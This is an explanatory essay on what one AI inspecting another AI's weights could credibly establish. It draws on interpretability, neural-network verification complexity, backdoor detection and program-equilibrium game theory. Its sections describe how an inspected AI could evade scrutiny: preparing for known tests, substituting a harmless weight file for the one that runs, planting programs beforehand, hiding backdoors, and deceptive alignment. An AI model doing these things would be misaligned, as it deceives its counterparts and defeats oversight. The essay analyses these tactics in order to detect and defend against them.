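# What partial inspection of another AI's weights could credibly establish

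## Weights, inspection and the case for limited claims

Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, and a trained neural network consists largely of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can study them for signs of what the system can do and how it is likely to behave. Developers and outside auditors already do this. One AI (the inspector) could in principle do the same to another (the subject), for instance before the two enter an agreement. No known method lets an inspector reliably read a subject's goals from its weights. An inspector might still establish something narrower, such as a limit on what the subject can do, but the value of that finding depends on how reliable it is when the subject wants to mislead the inspector.

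### Weights, activations and training

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of numbers W, adds a second list b, and applies a simple fixed function φ to the result, which gives h = φ(Wx + b). The next layer takes h as its input. The entries of W and b are the weights, and a single table that connects 4,096 numbers to another 4,096 holds about 16.8 million of them. Language models contain other operations, but these also use stored tables. The weights and the architecture (which operations the network performs and in what order) determine how the network turns inputs into outputs.

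Activations are the intermediate numbers, the h of each layer, that the network computes while it processes an input. They exist only once someone runs the network, and they differ from one input to the next, whereas the weights stay the same.

Training sets the weights. It usually starts from random values, scores the network's outputs with a formula called the training objective, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. The objective is either a loss (a measure of error) to reduce or a reward to increase. In the simplest version, the update is w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. Nobody picks the individual weights, and the file contains no explanation of what any of them is for.

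Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually for less time and on narrower data than the original training. Even a small amount can have large effects. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning large language models on a few harmful examples removed nearly all the safety measures their developers had built in.

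### What an inspector can reach

An inspector may have only the weight file to study as data. It may be able to run the model on inputs it chooses and record the outputs and activations. Or it may have a copy that it can train further. Someone with the file, the code and enough hardware could do all of this, so the level of access often depends more on what the parties agree to than on technical limits. Casper and colleagues describe one such agreement, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever tests they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. This does not fully protect the model. They judge that disclosing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do harm, but that an auditor may be able to reconstruct the model from the products of weights and activations.

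Papers define the usual labels for access differently. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for access that includes some view of the internals, such as activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not the weights. That paper also includes training data in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues put it in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. A report that an inspector had "white-box access" therefore does not show whether it saw any record of how the subject was made.

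Recent evidence about reading a network's weights without running it comes from small networks. Researchers at MIT reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, could tell from raw weights what a small network had learned to do. Goworek (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identify which game a network plays almost perfectly, but fall to chance when the weights are shuffled. The models therefore do use the weights, but mostly the layout of the input layer, and Goworek judges auditing from weights alone "possible but shallow". Two models translated one game-playing network into ordinary code that chose the same action in all 49,189 game states tested, but Astra had written that network directly rather than training it.

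The experiments in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 5.5 received the complete weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. Its successes seemed to come from recognizing familiar signatures, and there was no evidence that it could trace the computation of an arbitrary network. A network's shape alone can reveal a lot. For example, one with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs looks like a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. *Weight Oracles* (2026) reports better results from a language model trained specifically to read weights. The model performed the elementary operations of weight reading with 99% accuracy on unseen small networks, although ordinary code had to combine them. All of these networks are far smaller than any AI that might enter an agreement,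 and for a large AI, the weights file alone currently supports only modest claims.

An inspector can learn more by running the model and reading its activations. This allows the inspector to look for internal representations of particular concepts and alter them directly, which can expose failures that are hard to trigger through any ordinary input. Outputs alone leave a gap because, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a party watched only on a set of test inputs can behave as it likes on every other input. Such tests deter bad behaviour only if the subject cannot distinguish the real situation from a test.

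A trainable copy helps inspectors find abilities that a subject has but does not show. Developers often suppress an unwanted ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues recommend fine-tuning to reveal dormant abilities.

### Two senses of "partial"

An inspection can be partial because the inspector has limited access or because it asks a narrow question. An inspector with a trainable copy of the subject and a month of computing time has the best access possible, but it might use all of that time to find out whether the subject can write a working attack on one operating system. An inspector that sees only outputs but wants to know the subject's ultimate aims has a broad question and limited access.

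Asking a narrower question can produce stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a language model panders to its users' politics. The auditor could sample answers and look for pandering, or could test whether the model's internal representations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones at all. If no classifier could recover the difference from those representations, that would be stronger evidence against political pandering than any sample of answers that showed none, and the auditor would not need to understand the rest of the model.

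The subject also has reasons to prefer a narrow inspection. An inspector with full access can use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would change the result, to search for inputs that make the subject fail. Casper and colleagues count this as an advantage of white-box audits, but a subject facing a possible rival would see it as exposing its weaknesses and may agree only to limited disclosure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites work by DiGiovanni and Clifton showing that agents who can reveal private information conditionally, with a guarantee that doing so will not leave them worse off, can reach efficient outcomes that they could not reach otherwise.

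### From shared source code to learned networks

The hope that machines could trust each other by reading each other's code goes back at least to the 1980s. The standard setting is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004). The program reads the opponent's code, cooperates if it matches its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's copy would then defect.

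A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it will defect against a copy with one added comment, even though the comment doesn't change how the copy behaves. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) had already removed the need for identical code by using programs that look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. The theory of these program games has since grown, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents them as a natural model of dealings between AI agents, since programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot.

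Writers on the future of AI treated the idea as a forecast. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, recalls that early discussions often assumed elegant AI designs, with goals in a compact form such as a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes). In those discussions, AIs checking each other's source code was shorthand for the mutual understanding such designs would allow. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* predicted that AIs would go as far as merging their goals. Verification already looked like a weak point. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, thought it much easier for two AIs to check a new AI while building it together than to establish what code an existing one was running.

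Large learned networks made the forecast doubtful. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs that read each other's source code to humans who try to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Marcellino similarly doubts that formal proofs would help, since they may be computationally out of reach if the "source code" is a neural network. Leskelä notes that researchers have mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the nematode *C. elegans* but still mostly don't understand how it works.

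An inspector with a copy of a neural network can check a single decision by running the network on the known input. Duclaux and colleagues remark that a successful simulation is itself a proof of what a program does, although two AIs that each simulate the other may never finish. A promise that lasts for months is harder to check, because it covers every situation the subject may meet in that time, and no inspector can run them all. Checking it requires a general statement about the subject's behaviour. Such a statement may have a short proof if the subject is a short program, but for a large network the obvious candidate is a description of the subject's goals, which nobody knows how to extract.

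Interpretability researchers have also become less ambitious. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained why his team at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to narrower work that it can test on current ones. The team's statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, sets measurable progress on such proxy tasks as the standard. According to Wiblin, Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. That judgement is about methods used by humans, and an AI inspector might do better, although the weight-reading experiments of 2026 give little sign of it so far.

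Future systems may also be easier to interpret than present ones. Leskelä suggests that superhuman AIs might redesign themselves to be transparent if trust brought them enough gains from trade, and Dai, in a reply to *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, thinks repeated self-improvement is likely to produce stable and explicit values. Both possibilities concern AIs that have already redesigned themselves, so they do not help an inspector examining an ordinary network as training left it.

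### Two AIs and a promise

Suppose two AIs, A and B, come from different developers. Each is considering a promise that, for a fixed term, it will not break into the other's computers, sabotage them or tamper with their data. Both would be better off if both kept the promise, but each might gain by breaking it while the other kept it.

Under the definitions in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, B makes a commitment if it binds itself so that going back on the promise is impossible or costly, and the commitment is credible if A believes that B will follow through. B's assurances are not enough to make it credible. B is like a used-car seller who may honestly want to reveal the car's condition to a buyer who can't take the seller's word for it. Car buyers sometimes pay a mechanic to inspect the car, and A can similarly inspect B's weights. A cannot read B's goals from the weights, so it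 has to settle for bounded claims, which are precise statements about one property of the weights, each with its conditions and error rates. There are four kinds, shown here with invented examples.

| Claim | What it might say about the promise | What A would need |
|---|---|---|
| B cannot do X | Given these tools and this much time, B cannot break into a machine set up like A's | The file, for limits that follow from size; a trainable copy, to look for hidden ability |
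| B does, or does not, contain feature Y | B has no internal pattern that marks the moment when an inspection has ended | Activations on inputs that A chooses |
| B's training optimised objective Z | B's reward penalised any contact with machines outside its task | The weights, and usually the developer's code, data and training records |
| B's activations read a certain way on these inputs | On 500 questions about the promise, a test for deception stays below its alarm level | Activations on those inputs |

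If B cannot break into A's machines, A doesn't need to know B's goals to rule out that kind of interference. This makes a capability claim the most attractive of the four to A, but it is also the broadest, since it must hold for anything B might try under the stated conditions. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that corresponds to something the network represents. Finding one shows that B represents that thing, but not what B does with it. A claim about training describes B's history, and the goal B learned can differ from the training objective. For example, a network that earned its reward by leaving other machines alone may have learned to do so only where the penalty applied.

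The reading of B's activations usually comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label such as "this statement is deceptive" from the activations. A claim based on this reading is the easiest to test and the narrowest, since it covers only the inputs examined and that label.

These claims are credible only if they hold even when B wants to mislead A and has prepared for the test. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the black-box tests can adjust a model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. B may also prepare in ways that don't affect its weights. Leskelä points out that an agent could secretly change something in its environment before opening itself to inspection. For example, inspecting B's weights would not reveal a program that B had planted earlier on A's network.

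All four claims depend on two working assumptions. The first is that the file A inspects is the file that runs as B. Otherwise, B could hand over a harmless network and run another, and even a flawless inspection would describe a network that never runs. The second is that the weights stay unchanged for the term. If they change, a claim that was true at inspection could become false the next time someone fine-tuned B.

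## Why presence is easier to establish than absence

Suppose A wants to know whether B can break into a machine set up like A's. If A watches B do so once on a test machine, A knows that B can. If B tries and fails, A has learned only that one attempt failed. The claim that B does X on some input is existential, so one example proves it. Its negation, that B does X on no input, is a universal claim about every input B could receive, and the same example refutes it.

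A might want to establish both existential and universal claims about B. "B cannot do X" is universal. "B contains feature Y" is existential once the parties agree on what counts as Y, but "B does not contain Y" is universal because it covers every form in which the network might represent Y, including forms that a search for features would miss. A claim about a probe's readings on 500 listed questions becomes universal only if A wants to rely on it for other questions.

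Claims about averages are also much easier to check than universal ones. Suppose A draws 3,000 inputs at random from B's ordinary work and sees no misconduct. If B misbehaved on one such input in a thousand, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so A can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But B may misbehave only on one particular message, which random draws will almost never include. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) counts testing among the methods that cannot guarantee the absence of errors.

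### Error rates against a prepared subject

An inspection is sound if it flags every subject that violates the claim, and complete if it passes every subject that satisfies the claim. Real inspections are usually neither, so A needs to know two rates. The detection rate d is the share of violators that the inspection flags (1 if it is sound), and the false-alarm rate f is the share of honest subjects that it flags (0 if it is complete). Violators therefore pass at a rate of 1 − d and honest subjects at a rate of 1 − f.

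If A starts out thinking that B is honest with probability p, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a pass:

P(honest | pass) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

Suppose p is 0.5 and 95% of honest subjects pass. If only 5% of violators pass, the result is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025) = 0.95, and A has good reason to trust B. If violators have prepared for the test and 60% of them pass, the result is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.300), or about 0.61. The test and its false-alarm rate are the same in both cases, but A learns very little from a pass in the second case.

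A developer might honestly report the 5% figure after trials on models that nobody had prepared, but it's the wrong figure for A to use because a violator has good reason to prepare. Even if A thinks that only one violator in four would prepare, violators pass about 19% of the time and the probability of honesty after a pass drops to 0.84. Keeping the test secret might help for a while, but B has to consent to the inspection and will probably want to know what it involves. Cryptographers have also long followed Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence should work even if the adversary knows the method.

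Repeating the test may not help either. If five tests were independent and prepared violators passed each one 60% of the time, only about 8% would pass all five. However, a subject that has prepared for one test has probably prepared for similar ones, so A can't simply multiply the pass rates.

A learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. With the same numbers, 5% of honest subjects and 40% of prepared violators fail, so a subject that fails is a violator with probability 0.89. Preparation weakens evidence of absence much more than it weakens evidence of presence.

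### The cost of an exact answer

A could avoid error rates by proving the universal claim. In formal verification, an inspector states a property of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set", and a program tries to prove it or find a counterexample. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives robustness as perhaps the most famous example. A robust classifier gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a given one. Properties can also refer to activations. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) mentions checking whether activity in a chosen unit always leads to a certain output, so some claims about B's internals are verification problems of the same kind.

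Much of the theory concerns networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave other numbers unchanged: φ(z) = max(0, z). In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a program for verifying these networks and argued that the underlying problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly (in time polynomial in the size of the problem). NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time on some cases.

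A ReLU network is difficult to check because each unit can either pass its input on or output zero. Once an inspector fixes which of the two every unit does, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve efficiently. But n units have 2^n possible patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Katz and colleagues' program can often ignore most of the units. They ran it on 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units, and proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

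Katz and colleagues' proof of NP-completeness had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange later repaired. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they hadn't shown that a suitable input always has a short description. Without a bound on its length, the check might not be quick. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the pattern of active units and solve the resulting linear problem. Their argument also implies that if any suitable input exists, a short one does. The other half of the proof encodes a standard logic puzzle as a network, and the original encoding did not properly force real-valued inputs to stand for true or false. Sälzer and Lange fixed this too, and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

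*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) gives two results for narrow ReLU networks that take one number between 0 and 1. Deciding whether some input produces an output of 0 is NP-complete, and deciding whether every input produces at least ½ is coNP-complete. A "no" answer to a coNP problem has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. For example, *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a single failing input to certify that a rule does not hold for every input. Nobody knows a general way to write short certificates for "yes" answers to coNP-complete problems, and most complexity theorists expect that there isn't one.

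An inspector working alone may therefore find an existential question as slow to answer as a universal one, since finding an example could take exponential time. But B can show that it has a capability by giving A one example, which A can check quickly however long it took to find, while B usually has nothing as compact to show that it lacks one. B also has no incentive to volunteer the examples A most needs, those in which B breaks the promise.

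Other properties an inspector might want to verify are about as hard to check. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) finds that checking non-interference (roughly, that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs) is also coNP-complete for ReLU networks. If the inspector knows each weight only to within a range, verification is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP), even for linear networks that are easy to verify when the weights are known exactly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that even estimating a narrow network's worst-case output to within a fixed error is NP-hard.

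These are worst-case results, and a developer who wanted its network to be verifiable could try to build one that is easier to check. A violator could instead build one that is hard to check. Size is also a barrier at present. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes verifying networks of more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge. Researchers have proved some properties of small transformers (the architecture behind most language models), but a general-purpose AI is far larger.

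### Finite networks, loops and memory

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a fixed, finite network. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's input–output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It concerns a class of programs that includes some that run forever, whereas a single pass always ends after a known number of steps. The question is therefore decidable for such a network. In principle, an inspector could solve all 2^n linear problems for a ReLU network, or try every input to a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs, too many for any physical computer to try.

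An AI agent usually runs its network many times, reading its own earlier outputs and sometimes storing notes. *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies how hard it is to approximate the worst output reachable by a simple loop in which a network's output becomes its next input. The problem is NP-hard if it includes a limit on the number of steps, written as one mark per step. If the limit is written in binary, the problem is NEXP-hard, a far higher level of difficulty, because a few digits can specify an enormous number of steps. With no limit, the problem is undecidable.

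These networks compute with exact numbers, which can have any number of digits and so can store any amount of information. An agent with fixed numerical precision and fixed storage has finitely many possible states. If its surroundings are also finite and follow fixed rules, an inspector could in principle follow every run until it repeats or ends. But if the agent can write to an external memory that grows without limit, a network can serve as the control unit of a general-purpose computer, and Rice's theorem applies to the class of such agents. An agreement can avoid undecidability by fixing its term and capping storage, but exhaustive checking would still be far from feasible.

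### Hidden behaviour and its limits

A backdoor is a behaviour that a network shows only on inputs that meet a hidden condition, called the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for certain one-hidden-layer networks trained by random-feature methods, no polynomial-time inspector can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) claims a statistical version, which would hold even for an inspector with unlimited computing power. That claim covers deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer, discrete inputs and later layers that roughly preserve distances.

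The two results rule out a universal inspection method for confirming that a network has no hidden behaviour. They don't cover the transformers that A is likely to meet, and they don't imply that B has a backdoor. Methods that work on particular kinds of network or trigger may still be possible.

One such result concerns backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender with the weights can reconstruct the trigger condition if it has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, because a training procedure that can teach the condition to a model can also teach it to the defender. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to recover. But the defender needs representative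 examples of the trigger, which the weights don't supply, so the result doesn't help A find out whether B has a backdoor in the first place.

### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

An inspector has a better chance if it can examine an input at the moment the network receives it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case with a game between an attacker and a defender, in which each function answers 0 or 1:

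1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a given class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*. It sees a complete description of the function and must decide which pair it has.

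A class is defendable if some method wins with high probability whatever the attacker does. The attacker knows the method, so the guarantee holds even against a prepared opponent. The trigger in step 2 must be random because an attacker who chose it could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its best probability of winning depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The probability is 1 − Θ(VC × ε), or ½ if that is larger, where Θ hides a constant factor. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in ten million, VC × ε is 0.0001, so the defender almost always wins.

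Rarer exceptions are easier to catch because they are less likely to affect the defender's predictions. To predict the answer on a given input, the defender draws a small random sample of inputs, records the suspect function's answers and learns a new function from them. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most predictions differ from the suspect function's actual answer. If the exception is rare, the samples will probably miss it and the predictions will follow the original function. A more flexible class needs larger samples, which are more likely to include altered answers, so the defence works only if ε is small compared with 1/VC.

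The general version of this method takes exponential time. For defenders limited to polynomial time, the picture depends on the class:

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from random examples | Yes, by relearning and voting |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in about the time it takes to run the tree once |
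| Boolean circuits of polynomial size | No, under cryptographic assumptions |
| Boolean circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | Unknown |

The defence for decision trees works without relearning. A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds the answer. An exception that affects very few inputs has to involve a leaf many questions deep, which a random input rarely reaches in a tree of moderate size. The defender therefore only has to check how deep the given input goes. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic, because it uses how the function computes its answer, and they would like to find more examples. This defence is closer than relearning to what A hopes to do with B's weights, although a large neural network has no known equivalent of leaf depth.

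The negative result for circuits matters because polynomial-size circuits can represent any fixed-length computation that runs in polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues think their construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, but that a trained network could plausibly be obfuscated in a looser sense. They suggest that access to the whole training process might still give the defender enough information to find the trigger.

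Applying the game to A and B raises two further problems. The defender has to examine each input as it arrives, so A would need to monitor B throughout the term, not just inspect it once before the agreement. The game's trigger is also random, whereas if B wanted to cheat, it would choose an occasion when breaking the promise benefits it, such as the last day of the term. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar concern about deceptive alignment, where an AI learns to cooperate when it sees signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. That trigger isn't random either, and a defence that relearns the function may be unsatisfying because a similar learning process produced the deception.

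### Treating the model instead of certifying it

A and B could also agree to remove any backdoor without first finding out whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels u. Each round takes three calls, so the chance of an error is at most about 45%. Since most rounds are right, the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common answer, without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong.

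Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to learned models. Their method takes a suspect model that is accurate on average and produces answers that are essentially the same whichever accurate model it starts with, so someone who planted a backdoor has almost no influence over them. The defender can check average accuracy with a modest number of random examples and needs no other assumption about the model. The method only queries the model, so the defender doesn't need the weights.

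The defense needs an assumption about the task, such as that the correct answers are close to a linear function. In that case, the defender can take the input it cares about and choose two random points that lie on a line with it. The points are sampled so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, so the model is probably accurate there. The defender extends the line through the two answers to estimate the answer at the original input, repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables n, but the error can grow by a factor proportional to n, and an attacker can still control where the answer falls within that margin. Goldwasser and colleagues have similar results for polynomials. For another family, which includes shallow decision trees, their method produces an entire clean model.

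The attacker can choose any input as the trigger, a case the detection game excludes, but has no control over the task itself. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because a treatment that worked for every task would be no more efficient than training a new model from scratch, as Goldwasser and colleagues show.

For A and B, this would replace the question of whether B is clean with an agreement to use B only in treated form. Nobody has shown that the work of a general-purpose AI has the structure these methods need, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could help with real models. A narrow component, such as a system that scores requests for access, might be a more realistic candidate. The parties would also have to enforce the treatment. If it produces a new model, that model must run instead of the original. If it corrects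 individual answers without changing B's weights, every query during the term must go through it.

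## When a partial view is enough to sustain an agreement

An agreement between A and B can hold even if A remains unsure about B's goals, as long as B does better by keeping it than by breaking it. An inspection can give B that incentive if A's own conduct depends on the result. Game theorists have worked out how much the inspection must reveal when the players are small programs or follow simple rules, but large neural networks are a harder case.

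### The promise as a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose each AI either keeps the promise (cooperates) or breaks it (defects), and neither sees the other's choice in time to respond. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs, taken from Duclaux and colleagues, are T = 3 for defecting against a cooperator (the temptation), R = 2 for mutual cooperation (the reward), P = 0 for mutual defection (the punishment), and S = −1 for cooperating with a defector (the "sucker's payoff"). Any game of this form with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry traces the name in print to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa, although many writers credit Tucker.

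With these payoffs, an AI that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other AI 3. B therefore gains 1 by defecting whether A cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (0 instead of −1), and the same is true of A. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither AI can gain by changing its own choice alone. If A and B faced the same choice repeatedly, fear of retaliation might keep them cooperating. The one-shot game is a better model when a single breach could do so much damage that the victim could not retaliate.

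### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium, so reading code adds equilibria without removing mutual defection. In one of the new equilibria, both players submit the same program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Each then receives 2, and a player who switched programs would receive at most 0.

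*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which looks at what its opponent does instead of how its opponent is written. DUPOC checks every string of up to k characters to see whether it is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with DUPOC. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. No opponent can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only when it has found a proof that the opponent will too, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

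It is less obvious what happens when DUPOC meets a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. It says that if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument for DUPOC has three steps:

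1. Take the statement "both copies cooperate". If it had a proof short enough for the copies to find, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
2. The proof system can verify step 1, because it only involves how the two programs work.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

The full argument needs a version of the theorem that tracks proof lengths. Nobody has worked out how large k has to be, and *Math for AI safety* lists this as an open problem.

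Two copies of CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier than DUPOC because it gives an opponent the benefit of the doubt. The argument is the same as for DUPOC with the two actions swapped, so each copy finds a proof that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open question by proving that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. A program's default action when it has no proof can thus decide the outcome, and not always in the direction its name suggests.

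Language models may offer a more practical way to read an opponent's program than proof search. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of programs, on the grounds that the original form of program equilibrium faces serious practical hurdles. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models predict and classify program strategies, and had the models play program games themselves. Both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged. The players in these games see submitted code, which is far easier to read than a network's weights.

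### Cooperation from a single number

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows that players can sustain cooperation with much less information. Each player submits a policy, and each policy receives one noisy number that measures how different the two policies are. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets G for mutual cooperation, G + 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. With G = 3, this is A and B's game with 1 added to every payoff.

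In the paper's main example, players 1 and 2 choose thresholds θ₁ and θ₂. Each player's policy then receives the number |θ₁ − θ₂| + Z, where Z is noise drawn separately for each player, uniformly between 0 and 1. The policy cooperates if this number is no higher than its own threshold.

Suppose both players choose a threshold of 1. The policies are identical, so the number never exceeds 1. Both players always cooperate, and each receives 3. Now suppose player 1 lowers its threshold by δ, where δ is at most ½, so that it can sometimes defect:

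- The difference between the policies rises from 0 to δ.
- Player 1 cooperates only if δ + Z ≤ 1 − δ, which has probability 1 − 2δ.
- Player 2 cooperates only if δ + Z ≤ 1, which has probability 1 − δ.

Player 1 receives 3 whenever player 2 cooperates, plus 1 whenever player 1 defects. Its expected payoff is therefore 3(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3 − δ, down from 3. Lowering the threshold by more than ½ reduces the payoff further, because player 1 is already defecting all the time and the change only makes player 2 less likely to cooperate. For other values of G, the payoff is G − (G − 2)δ, so the equilibrium requires G to be at least 2.

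The example also has less attractive equilibria. If both players choose a threshold of 0.5, each cooperates half the time and receives 2, and neither gains by changing their threshold alone. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, both players always defect. Seeing the number makes full cooperation stable, but the players still have to coordinate on that outcome.

The paper also proves a folk theorem, which is that a suitable measure of difference can support the outcomes that give each player at least its minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to. In this game the minimax payoff is 1, the same as for mutual defection. Full transparency supports the same outcomes.

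A single well-chosen bit can be enough to sustain an agreement. Suppose two players agree on a pair of policies, and the measure returns 0 if both submit their agreed policies and 1 otherwise. Each agreed policy cooperates when it sees 0 and defects when it sees 1. A player who submits a different policy therefore changes the bit to 1 and loses the other's cooperation.

The theorem shows how little information the players need to receive, but it doesn't cover how hard that information is to produce. Whatever computes the bit must be able to recognize the agreed policy. For A and B, the ideal bit would report whether B is a network that keeps its promise, but nobody knows how to determine that from weights. A bounded claim is a less informative bit that an inspector might be able to compute.

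A badly chosen measure can also support lopsided agreements. With G = 2, one measure allows an equilibrium where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time. The paper proves that such an equilibrium can't be the best available in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma if the measure treats the players symmetrically, is lowest for exact copies, and reveals little about very different policies. Under those conditions, the player who was doing worse could gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

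The paper's experiments used small neural networks in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the cooperative action was hard to learn. In 26 runs, two networks started from random weights and took turns adapting to each other, and generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against both copies of itself and random policies, and 26 of those runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff across the 28 runs was about −2.8, where mutual defection gives −5 and mutual cooperation gives −1. The experimenters computed the difference between the networks from their outputs, so neither network had to inspect the other's weights, and neither could falsify the number.

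### What the inspection must rule out

Duclaux and colleagues give a more general account of partial information. They use a transparency map, which specifies the belief A's program receives for each program B might submit. A belief is a list of probabilities over all the programs B could have submitted. Under full transparency, the belief puts probability 1 on B's actual program, and with no transparency, it is the same whatever B submits. Under partial transparency, it might divide the probability among several similar programs. A second map specifies the beliefs B's program receives about A's.

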